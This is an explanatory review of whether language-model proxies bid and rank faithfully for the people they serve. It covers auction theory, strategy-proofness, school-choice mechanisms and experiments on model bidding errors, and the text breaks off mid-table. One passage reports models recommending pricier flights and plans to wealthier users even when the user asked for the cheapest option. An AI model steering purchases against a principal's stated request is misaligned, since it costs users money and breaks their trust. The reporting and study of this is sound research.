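# Whether language model agents report preferences faithfully in auctions and markets

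## How a language model takes part in a market, and what counts as a faithful report

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to buy, bid and choose for people. Users give them access to inboxes, calendars and financial accounts so they can do jobs like booking a flight or picking a health insurance plan. Advertisers leave their bidding to more specialised programs called autobidders. In both cases, a program rather than the buyer writes the message sent to the market, and the outcome depends on that message.

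In economics, the principal is the person or firm that delegates. A proxy is the program that sends bids, rankings or offers for a principal. How well the proxy's messages match what the principal wants matters to everyone in the market, not just the principal, because most market rules work well only when the messages are true.

The idea of software as an economic actor is older than today's chatbots. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, described the field of AI as an attempt to build rational agents that perceive the world and act to advance specified goals. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, credits them with anticipating that machines would come to transact in markets. Such agents would fit economic theory fairly well, since it assumes that people understand the rules and pursue their interests without mistakes. But language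 models learned from human text, and it is an open question how closely they resemble these rational agents.

### Why markets ask for preferences

A seller with one painting and three interested buyers wants to know who values it most. Only the buyers know what it is worth to them, and each has a reason to hide this. The same problem arises whenever people share a cost. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that each person gains by pretending to care less about a public good, such as clean air, than they do.

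Leonid Hurwicz gave the problem its modern form. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes how he treated a market as a communication system. Participants send messages, and a rule set in advance for everyone, called a mechanism, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what. In school admissions, the messages are rankings of schools, and no money changes hands. The outcome depends only on the messages, so false messages can send the item to the wrong buyer or the school place to the wrong pupil.

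Whether people have a reason to send false messages depends on the rule. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth at most 60 to one bidder, and nobody else knows this figure, which is called the bidder's private value. If the strongest rival bids 50, a bid of 60 wins at a price of 50, for a profit of 10. A bid of 55 or 90 would win at the same price, and a bid below 50 would lose. If the rival bids 70 instead, a bid of 60 loses and earns nothing, but winning would mean paying 70 for something worth 60. No bid beats 60 in either case. The same is true for any rival bid, because the bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do.

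In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so bidding your true value never earns a profit. A bidder who values the item at 60 and bids 60 earns nothing, whether they beat a rival bid of 50 or lose to one of 70. A bid of 55 would still have beaten the rival bid of 50 and made a profit of 5.

| Bid (value 60) | Second-price, rival at 50 | Second-price, rival at 70 | First-price, rival at 50 | First-price, rival at 70 |
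|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −20 |

Shading means bidding below one's value to keep a profit, and the right amount depends on guesses about the competition. Suppose a bidder whose value is 60 thinks the strongest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100 and earns 60 − b when it wins. The expected profit is (60 − b) × b/100, which peaks at 9 when the bid is 30. A bidder who expects tougher rivals should bid more. Dube uses the general expression for expected profit, (v − b)F(b), where v is the value and F(b) is the chance that the rival bids less than b. An honest bid, b = v, makes the expected profit zero whatever the rival bids.

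The second-price auction is strategy-proof, which means that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) gives the formal condition. In simpler notation, let t be a participant's true preferences, t′ any false version, s the reports of everyone else, f the rule and u the participant's payoff. The rule is strategy-proof if u(f(t, s), t) ≥ u(f(t′, s), t) for every participant and every choice of t, t′ and s.

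A mechanism is incentive compatible, in the weaker sense now widely used, if truthful reporting is each participant's best choice when the others are truthful. Hurwicz's 1972 definition was the stronger one, strategy-proofness, so older work sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably. Few rules are strategy-proof. When there are three or more possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one participant always gets their favourite. The theorem does not apply to auctions, because payments restrict how people can rank the outcomes, since everyone would rather pay less.

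According to the revelation principle, a designer can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with one that asks participants for their preferences and makes honesty an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. The designer builds the participants' strategies into the rule. For example, in a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are uniformly distributed from zero upwards, each bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium. An auctioneer could instead ask for the values and multiply each by two thirds to get the bids. The bidder with value 60 then does best to report 60, and the auctioneer's software enters a bid of 40.

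That advice holds only if the others are honest too. If the rivals reported values close to zero, a much lower report would win just as surely and cost less, so the arrangement is incentive compatible but not strategy-proof. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and Novikov also caution that the honest equilibrium need not be the only one.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that even in a strategy-proof mechanism, participants may fail to recognise, trust or follow the honest strategy, and people in laboratory experiments do sometimes misreport under such rules. The way a mechanism is presented may contribute to this. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) separates the mechanism, which turns actions into outcomes, from the interface through which participants enter those actions. For example, an auctioneer can run the second-price rule with sealed bids or as a clock auction,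 in which the price rises, each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave, and the winner pays the price at which the last rival left.

### From the person to the bid

The discussion so far assumes that people report their own preferences. Under delegation, the principal describes a preference to the proxy, which estimates that preference and sends a message to the mechanism. A report is faithful if it states the principal's actual preferences. Any message that differs from them is a misreport, whether accidental or deliberate.

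*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) designs auctions with this structure. The auctioneer deals only with proxies. Each is an elicitation proxy, meaning that it asks its person questions to refine its estimate of what they would pay for different bundles of goods. One example is a farmers' market selling an apple, a banana and a strawberry, with a shopper, Carlos, who only likes red fruit and has a budget of $7.

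That sentence about Carlos is a description, so an auctioneer can't use it as it stands. To turn it into numbers, the proxy has to decide whether the apple is red, how much of the $7 a strawberry is worth to him, and whether he would want both. These answers make up the estimate. The message is a list of bundles with a value next to each.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Carlos may forget to mention that he already has apples at home, or the proxy may mistake a green apple for a red one. The proxy may also estimate a value correctly but report a different one. Huang and colleagues intentionally built this into one of their designs, which multiplies inferred values by 0.75 before reporting them so that the person doesn't overpay when the model guesses too high.

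Dube names the whole arrangement the delegation stack and describes it as the revelation principle "run in production". The principal states a preference and software works out the bid, much as the auctioneer's software did in the three-bidder example. The textbook construction assumes that the software plays the participant's best strategy, but a real proxy might not. Suppose a proxy in a first-price auction bids whatever value its principal types in. The principal with value 60 who types 60 earns nothing, but could have made 5 by typing 55 against a rival at 50.

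So honesty has to be assessed twice, between the principal and the proxy and between the proxy and the market, and the answers can differ. Dube measures the principal's temptation to misreport by within-range regret, the gap between what a proxy earns after an honest report and the most it could earn after any report. Huang and colleagues assume that people answer their proxies truthfully, which is in line with a long tradition in auction theory but leaves out this temptation.

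### Four ways to arrive at a false bid

Suppose an item is worth 60 to a principal and the market receives a bid of 45. We cannot tell from the bid alone why it is lower than the item's value.

Shading could be a mistake. In a second-price auction, a model that wrongly applies the first-price rule and shades its bid misses a profit of 10 whenever the best rival bid is 50, and gains nothing in return.

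It could also be strategy on the principal's behalf. In a first-price auction, a bid of 45 may be excellent for the principal because it understates the value. A loyal proxy takes the best action for the principal among those it can take after an honest report, so it will send unfaithful messages under some rules. An observer who knows nothing about the rivals can take truthfulness as a sign of good service only if the rule is strategy-proof.

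A third possibility is that the model has a leaning of its own. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance plans and graduate programmes to invented users who made identical requests but differed in their circumstances. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. In one run, the user wanted the most affordable fare to Chicago. Without personal data, the model offered a $91 economy ticket. After reading three emails about the user's finances, it recommended a $601 business-class seat, although the $91 ticket was still available.

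Some of the models steered users toward more expensive seats even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to defend as a guess about what a rich traveller likes. With a vaguer request, such as a mention of a meeting in Chicago, the more expensive seat could be a reasonable guess, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap alone does not show harm.

Finally, the principal may have described the preference wrongly or left part of it out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent followed the instruction, but the instruction omitted something the traveller cared about. Ellis and Huang distinguish this failure from technical errors by the model and from cases where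 the model's preferences differ from the person's, and they consider it the main problem in their setting. Their agents choose between lotteries, where nobody gains from a false report, so their list does not need to include strategic misreporting.

Some of a model's preferences are given to it in its instructions, such as "this item is worth 60 to you" or "earn as much profit as you can". Its own preferences are whatever determines its choice when the instructions don't. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured one of these by offering twelve models menus of investments without telling them how much risk to accept. For instance, a model might choose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% (a measure of how widely returns vary) and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

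All twelve models were risk averse, to a degree that varied with the company that made them. They ranked the investments consistently, but how strongly they favoured one over another could change when an option moved to a different place in the menu or when the experimenters added a third option that was plainly worse. "Preference" here means a regularity in choices, and training can change it, as Buchanan and Foster showed by tuning a model to risk attitudes they had picked in advance. This use of the word leaves open whether the model wants anything. Priyanshu and colleagues likewise assume neither intentions nor a utility function in the models they test.

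A model's default attitude to risk can affect its bid even when it has the correct value. In a first-price auction, a bidder who dislikes risk bids closer to their value, accepting a higher price for a better chance of winning. If a principal states a value of 60 but says nothing about risk, the bid therefore depends partly on the model's default. In a second-price auction the default should make no difference, because 60 is the best bid whatever rivals bid.

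### Starting from the last link

Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations in advance by using induced values, a method from laboratory economics in which they assign each bidder a private value and so know the true answer. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. In the simplest setting, the experimenters draw a value between 0 and 49 for each of three bidders. Each bidder is a separate request to the same language model, with a prompt that contains the auction rules, the bidder's value and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The model returns a short plan and an action in separate tags, and a program reads the bid from the ACTION tag, picks the winner and calculates the payments. In a clock auction, the action is a decision to stay or leave at each price.

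Here the experimenter assigns the preference, so nobody can have misdescribed it and the proxy has nothing to estimate. The stated goal of maximizing expected profit also fixes the attitude to risk, at least in principle. In a second-price auction, bidders also have no strategic reason to bid below their value, so a bid of 45 from a bidder with a value of 48 must come from a mistake or some bias in the model. Bidders in a first-price auction do have such a reason, but theory predicts how much they should bid, which is two thirds of their value when there are three bidders.

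Few real principals know their exact value, so a model that bids perfectly under these conditions could still serve a person badly. But a model that bids wrongly when given an exact value and a clear goal is unlikely to do better with a vague description. The last of the three links, from a known value to a bid, allows the cleanest test and is the natural place to begin.

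## Bids in auctions when the model is told the value

Shah and colleagues told five language models exactly what each item was worth to them and had them bid in more than 1,000 auctions. Three were large models that answer without reasoning at length first: OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025). The other two were GPT-5-mini (August 2025), which reasons through each decision before answering, and Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model that Meta released in April 2024. Each model bid only against copies of itself.

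The main aim of the experiments was to see whether models could stand in for people when a designer compares auction rules. The GPT-4o auctions cost under $400 in total, while a comparable experiment with people costs about $15,000. The same data also show how accurately each model turns a known value into a bid, which matters to someone who delegates their bidding to a model.

### Seven auctions and a human baseline

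Every auction in the main comparison had three bidders. The two simplest formats were first-price and second-price auctions with independent values, each drawn separately from between 0 and 49. Three more formats used affiliated values, which tend to be high or low together because each is the sum of a number between 0 and 29 that all three bidders share and a personal number between 0 and 20. These were a sealed second-price auction and two clock auctions, an open one in which bidders learn when a rival leaves and a closed one in which they don't. The last two formats were first-price and second-price auctions with a common value, where the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much.

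Shah and colleagues also needed human bids for comparison, but published experiments usually report only summaries, such as the share of people who bid above their value. They fitted a simple model of human bidding to each set of summaries and simulated bids from it. For example, they assumed, based on Shengwu Li's 2017 experiment, that about half of people in a sealed second-price auction bid their value, 40% bid more and 10% bid less. The resulting baselines are approximate. For second-price auctions with independent values, they estimated the average human error at 5.7%, but anything from about 4.5% to 6.8% would fit the published summaries.

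That percentage is the average absolute difference between actual and theoretical bids, divided by the average theoretical bid, so bids that are too high don't cancel out bids that are too low. Suppose bidders with values of 15, 30 and 45 bid 12, 30 and 48. In a second-price auction, the theoretical bids equal the values, so the errors are 3, 0 and 3. Their average is 2, which is 6.7% of the average theoretical bid of 30. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the theoretical bids are two thirds of the values, or 10, 20 and 30, so the errors are 2, 10 and 18. Their average is 10, which is 50% of the average theoretical bid of 20.

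The table gives this error for each format, in per cent. A dash means that there were fewer than ten usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values, first-price | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Independent values, second-price | 5.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Affiliated values, second-price | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
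| Affiliated values, closed clock | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Affiliated values, open clock | 3.5 | – | – | 0.8 | 5.7 | – |
| Common value, first-price | 47.6 | 30.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Common value, second-price | 18.2 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 32.3 |

### Bidding too high and bidding too low

People in second-price auctions mostly bid too much. In John Kagel and Dan Levin's 1993 experiments, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% matched it and 6% were below. Most of the models that make errors tend to bid too little. Among bids more than 2% from value, 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama-3-8B's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bid too high, as people do. GPT-5-mini was off by more than 2% in only one of its 87 bids.

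In first-price auctions, people and the three large models all shade their bids too little, so they bid more than the theoretical amount. The errors of 24.8% for people and 27.6% for GPT-4o aren't directly comparable because the auctions had different numbers of bidders. The human figure comes from auctions with five bidders, where the theoretical bid is four fifths of value and an unshaded bid would be 25% too high. With three bidders, as in GPT-4o's auctions, an unshaded bid would be 50% too high. GPT-4o's error is about what a bidder would make by always bidding 85% of value.

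The same bidder would be 15% too low in a second-price auction, so a single habit can look like overbidding under one rule and underbidding under the other. There is good evidence that GPT-4o has such a habit. *Engineering Simplicity*, which Zhu and Shah also led, analysed the short plans models write before they bid. GPT-4o stated an intention to bid below value in 66% of its first-price plans, 68% of its second-price plans and 60% of its plans for third-price auctions, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. Its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of value under all three rules. In a third-price auction with three bidders, the theoretical bid is twice the bidder's value.

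One of GPT-4o's second-price plans began, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." This is reasonable advice for a first-price auction. Gemini 2.0 Flash also planned to bid low whatever the payment rule. When a plan named an amount, the bid was nearly always the same or very close, so the mistake was already in the plan.

A principal's loss from this habit depends on the auction. Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 faces two rivals who bid as theory predicts and whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best bid is 60 in a second-price auction and 40 in a first-price auction, and the expected profit is 7.20 in both. A bid of 51, which is 85% of value, reduces the expected profit by 6% in the second-price auction, to 6.76, and by 27% in the first-price auction, to 5.27. Llama-3-8B's bids were often far lower. In the second-price auction, a bid of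 27, or 45% of value, would earn an expected 3.06, less than half of the maximum.

Extra instructions can also make bids worse. A bidder's attitude to risk should make no difference in a second-price auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, using values of up to 49. On average, the four models bid 4.71 below value when told to be risk averse, compared with 2.67 below without that instruction. When told to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 8.40 above value on average. A principal who mentions being cautious could therefore get a less faithful bid than one who states only a value.

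### How much the match with people means

Shah and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't be used to predict the size or direction of human errors, but that the three large models can help predict which of two auction formats people will play worse. In eight of the ten possible pairs of the five private-value formats, GPT-4o and people make bigger errors in the same format. All three large models also make bigger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do.

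Matching the human ordering of errors across first-price and second-price auctions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could do so without paying any attention to the rules. Always bidding 85% of value produces the human ordering, with an error of 27.5% in the first-price auction and 15% in the second-price auction. A fixed fraction could also explain why Llama-3-8B's ordering is the reverse. Always bidding 45% of value would give errors of 33% in the first-price auction and 55% in the second-price auction, fairly close to the model's actual errors of 38% and 55%.

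The results from the clock auctions are more convincing. With affiliated values, GPT-4o's error falls from 10.7% with sealed bids to 0.8% in the open clock, while people's error falls from 9.3% to 3.5%. However, there are fewer data for the clock auctions because Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each produced enough usable bids in only one of the two clock formats. GPT-5-mini produced none because it stated the correct strategy instead of answering at each price.

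GPT-4o also responded to closing rules much as people do. In a simplified version of eBay, bidders set a maximum and the site raised their bids only as far as necessary. The eventual winner made the decisive increase in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, compared with 2 of 30 when the rules extended the auction after a late winning bid. Field studies of human bidders found the same contrast between eBay, which had fixed closing times, and early Amazon auctions, which didn't.

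The exact percentages are less reliable than the orderings. GPT-4o's second-price error varied with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The error was 8.7% at 0.5, the temperature Shah and colleagues used for their main results, but 14.8% at 0.1 and 12.9% at 1.0. GPT-4o did not improve with practice over 15 rounds with feedback, and its first-price error was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five.

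### Newer models and time to reason

GPT-5 mini's near-perfect bids suggest that newer models can avoid the errors 2024 models made with private values. *Engineering Simplicity* supports this with tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini (August 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026). Under the standard description of a second-price auction, these models' bids differed from their values by 0.03 on average. Many of their plans included a formal argument for bidding one's value, which older models' plans almost never did.

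But this accuracy depended on the wording. When the researchers described the same rule in terms of a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7. In many of its plans, it calculated the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, two thirds of value, and applied it to the wrong auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 0.12 to 2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A similar description had no reliable effect on people in a 2023 experiment by Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues. So a principal whose model bids perfectly under one description can't assume it will do so on a site that explains the rule differently.

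First-price auctions are harder because the bidder also has to judge how likely each bid is to win. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by giving each model its value and a menu of five or seven possible bids, with an estimated chance of winning for each. The model had to choose the bid with the highest expected profit. For example, suppose a bidder with a value of 60 can bid 20, 30, 40 or 50, with winning chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The expected profits are 8, 9, 8 and 5, so the best choice is 30.

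They tested six small open reasoning models released in 2025, including three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The chances came from real eBay closing prices for handheld computers, games consoles and watches, and from a simulated advertising market. On the eBay menus, choosing at random would earn 71% of the highest possible expected profit. Models that had to answer immediately earned only slightly more, 72% to 78%. With 768 tokens of reasoning (the word fragments that models read and write), they earned 83% to 95%. Five of the models were also allowed up to 4,096 tokens and could stop when ready, and they earned 96% to 98%. A simple calculator earned 98%, slightly short of perfect because the scores came from a separate set of auctions.

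A model that stops reasoning too early can lose much of its principal's profit, even when the task is just multiplication and comparison. The extra reasoning cost about a cent or less per decision. Arithmetic mistakes were rare in five of the six models. More often, a model calculated that one bid was best and then chose another. In one case, a Qwen3 model correctly worked out that option A was the best so far, ran out of tokens while calculating option E, and answered C, the highest bid on the menu. Without a forced limit, it finished the list and chose A.

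The wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid, regardless of its position in the list. This fits with the large models' tendency to shade their bids too little in first-price auctions, and suggests that misjudging the competition isn't the only cause. With 768 tokens, wrong answers cost bidders between 7% and 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned.

Some of the apparent errors came from how Khaleti and colleagues asked for the answer. They had been requesting a choice while the model's reasoning section was still open. When they closed it first, the weakest model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, recovered 84% of the gap between an immediate answer and the calculator, up from 42%. They also wrote a program that flagged suspicious bids by comparing each answer with the profits in the model's reasoning. Replacing those bids with the calculator's choice recovered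 84% to 100% of the gap across all six models.

### Efficient outcomes with false bids

A principal often can't tell from an auction's result whether the bids were faithful. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Llama 4 Scout (April 2025). Three bidders competed for one item, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. Both models reached the efficient outcome every time, meaning the item went to the bidder who valued it most. The winning bid equaled the bidder's value in all 30 of Llama 4 Scout's auctions, but in only one of Llama 3.1 8B's.

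Llama 3.1 8B usually bid close to its value. Its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged 0.93 below value. With the next bidder at 65, the model wins and pays 65 with any bid in that range, so these errors did not reduce its profit. If the next bidder had valued the item at 85 and bid honestly, the model would have lost the item by bidding 75 and missed a profit of 5. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only whether outcomes were efficient would have seen no difference between the models.

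The experiment has only 30 auctions, and the winner's value must have been 90 in all of them, because Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 and was truthful each time. The results show that the model was consistent on one problem, but not how it would handle other values. The truthfulness scores also leave out losing bids, even though the highest losing bid sets the price in a second-price auction.

Albayaydh and Zhao's first results for Llama 4 Scout were also wrong. The program that read the replies took the first number it found as the bid, but in some replies that number came from a numbered list of reasoning steps. This error made the model look less truthful than it was. They changed the program to take the last number and reran the experiment.

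### Auctions with a common value

So far each bidder has known what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, such as one for drilling rights, the item is worth the same to everyone, but bidders can only estimate its value. Suppose an oil field is worth 25, and three firms estimate it at 15, 25 and 35. If each bids a little below its estimate, the firm that guessed 35 wins and pays more than the field is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. To avoid it, bidders have to allow for being most likely to win when their estimate is too high.

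The correction for the winner's curse can be large. If estimates can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, with all errors equally likely, the highest of n estimates is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With errors of up to 20, the average overestimate is 10 for three bidders and 15 for seven. The curse is usually worse in first-price auctions, because the winner pays a price based on their own overestimate. In second-price auctions, the price depends on the next-highest estimate, which is 25 in the oil field example.

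GPT-4o was subject to the winner's curse in Shah and colleagues' auctions. Under the first-price rule, winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, and no winner made a profit in the seven-bidder auctions. Under the second-price rule, winners gained an average of 1.30 with four bidders but lost 2.83 with seven. People also lose more when there are more bidders. In Kagel and Levin's 1986 first-price experiments, winners lost about 1.68 with four bidders and 3.68 with seven.

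All five models, like people, made bigger errors under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule. Even GPT-5-mini, which was almost perfect with private values, had errors of 30.2% under the first-price rule and 14.8% under the second-price rule. Each figure comes from only about 30 bids, but they suggest that private-value auctions alone are not enough to judge a model. Most things people buy have some common value, if only because the buyer might want to resell them.

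Experience only partly corrects people's bidding mistakes. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits a 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel, in which two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4 and bid in a second-price auction for an item worth the sum of the two numbers. A naive bidder adds the average number, 2.5, to their own. In equilibrium, bidders double their own number, because someone who only just wins has a rival with the same number. For a bidder who sees a 1, the naive bid is 3.5 and the equilibrium bid is 2. The formula that best fits experienced bidders gives 3.33, so experienced bidders with low numbers were still bidding almost naively.

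Feedback can also help models, at least in this kind of auction. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents shaded their bids somewhat but still suffered the winner's curse when their estimates were high, and that seeing past results made it less severe. This doesn't conflict with GPT-4o's failure to improve over 15 rounds, because those auctions had private values. The paper also reports that equilibrium bidding may no longer be the best response when the competitors are models, especially if they bid aggressively. A proxy that uses the textbook equilibrium strategy could therefore do badly for its principal in a market full of other proxies.

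### Several items and a limited budget

Real bidders often spread a budget over many purchases, and a model that can handle one auction may not manage this. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this, called AucArena, in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*. Three bidders compete for ten items, sold one at a time in auctions where the price rises until one bidder is left. Each bidder has a budget of $20,000 or $40,000. An item's true value is twice its starting price, but by default the bidders see an estimate that is 10% too high. A bidder who pays $4,300 for an item with an estimate of $4,400 and a true value of $4,000 appears to make $100 but loses $300.

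AucArena tested models from 2023, of which GPT-4 (June 2023 version) did best. Before each item, the models rated how much they wanted the remaining ones. These ratings predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 then bid (a correlation of 0.63), but predicted GPT-3.5 Turbo's (November 2023) bidding poorly (0.15). Llama 2 13B withdrew from every auction. A simple program that raised the price by the minimum amount, up to a fixed number of bids per item, beat most of the models in most settings. Chen and colleagues also found that a plan the model never updated could be worse than no plan.

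Simple programs still beat most low-cost models in 2026. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) adapted a card game in which four players use auctions and secret offers to collect sets of four animals. They ran 242 games with seven models released between mid-2025 and early 2026 and three hand-written programs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) came first. A program that tracked the cards and its rivals' money came second, and another that simply tried to complete sets finished above five of the seven models.

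In *Cattle Trade*, overbidding means offering more money than the player has, which reveals the player's wealth and restarts the auction. The programs never overbid. The models overbid in between 0% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 1.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) of auctions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which finished last, also paid too much for cards it couldn't turn into sets. It earned a median of 0.23 points per coin spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash.

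DeepSeek v3.2 (December 2025) once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. This looks like a mistake, but Müller and Müller caution that it could have been deliberate, and the programs often raised their own bids too. A card's worth depends on what else the player holds and how many sets they complete, so there is no single true value to compare a bid with. All seven models ran at a low reasoning setting, which may explain some of their poor results.

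## Rankings in matching markets

Some things are allocated without prices. Many countries ban the sale of kidneys, and public schools don't sell places to the highest bidder. In markets like these, people often submit a ranking instead of a bid, and a fixed procedure uses the rankings to match people with places.

A proxy has a simpler task in a matching market than in an auction. To be faithful, it only has to copy its principal's order of preference, without calculating profits or odds. It may still have an incentive to misreport, because under some procedures a false ranking can get the principal a better match.

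### Three students and three schools

Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024), in *School Choice with Consent*, work through an example with three students and three schools, each with a single place. The students are called Ana, Ben and Cara here, and the schools Park, Hill and Lake. Local rules give some students priority at a school, for instance because they live nearby or have a sibling there.

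| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true ranking | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Ben's true ranking | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Cara's true ranking | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Priority at Park | Cara | Ana | Ben |
| Priority at Hill | Ana | Ben | Cara |

The Boston mechanism, which Seattle, Minneapolis and other American cities have also used, makes every offer final. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and fills its places in order of priority. In the second round, it offers any remaining places to unassigned students who ranked it second, and so on.

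If all three students rank the schools honestly, Ana and Ben both apply to Park, which takes Ana. Hill takes Cara, its only applicant. Hill was Ben's second choice, but it is now full, so he goes to Lake, his last choice. If Ben instead falsely ranks Hill first, he gets its place because he has priority over Cara, and she goes to Lake.

Some officials and journalists have recommended such tactics. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, quote advice from the Minneapolis placement centre that parents should name a true favourite first and "realistic" choices after it. A newspaper in St. Petersburg, Florida, warned parents against aiming too high with their first choice.

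Deferred acceptance uses the same rankings and priorities, but schools only hold applicants provisionally. A rejected student applies to the next school on their list, and that school keeps the applicant with the highest priority, even if it must drop someone it was already holding.

| Step | New applications | Park holds | Hill holds | Lake holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to Park, Cara to Hill | Ana | Cara | – |
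| 2 | Ben to Hill | Ana | Ben | – |
| 3 | Cara to Park | Cara | Ben | – |
| 4 | Ana to Hill | Cara | Ana | – |
| 5 | Ben to Lake | Cara | Ana | Ben |

Ranking Hill first doesn't help Ben here. Hill would hold him at first and reject Cara, who would take Park from Ana, and Ana would then take Hill from Ben. He would end up at Lake whichever of the six possible rankings he submitted. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the students because a student rejected by a favourite school still has full priority at the next one, so ranking the favourite first doesn't reduce the student's chances there.

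The match is also stable, meaning that no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. However, it isn't efficient for the students. Ana and Cara would both prefer to swap places, and Ben's place wouldn't change. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because it would put Cara at Hill. Ben would rather be at Hill than at his own school, and he has priority over Cara there.

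Three other mechanisms do not guarantee stability, and all of them can produce that swap. In top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. Here Ana points to Park, Park to Cara, Cara to Hill and Hill to Ana. This forms a loop, so Ana gets Park and Cara gets Hill.

Random serial dictatorship ignores the schools' priorities. A computer puts the students in a random order and gives each in turn the remaining place they ranked highest. This is also strategy-proof, and more obviously so, because a false ranking can never get a student a place they like more.

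Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance starts with the ordinary procedure and then looks for students who kept someone else out of a school but later lost the place themselves. Ben did this at Hill, where he displaced Cara in step 2 and lost the place to Ana in step 4. The mechanism deletes Hill from Ben's list and runs the procedure again. Ana and Cara now get their first choices, and Ben goes to Lake as before. This mechanism is not strategy-proof, although lies that work are hard to find.

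### How truthfully models rank

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (June 2026), Yukihiro Hoshino, Ayato Kitadai and Nariaki Nishino tested all five mechanisms with model proxies. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with its reasoning mode off, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025). In each market, five proxies applied for five places. Each proxy knew its own true ranking, the other applicants' rankings, the priorities for every place and the rules of the mechanism. The instructions didn't name the mechanism or say whether honesty was the best strategy.

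The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They used five preference profiles (fixed sets of rankings and priorities) and three settings: a job market, high school admissions and nursery places. They ran each combination 100 times with each model, totalling 15,000 matches under the five mechanisms. A report counted as truthful only if the whole list was in the agent's true order of preference.

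The table shows the models' rates alongside those the paper cites for people. For both versions of deferred acceptance, the models' rates are averages over the two profiles in which some applicants can gain by misreporting under the adjusted version.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | 45–55%; about 72% in another study |
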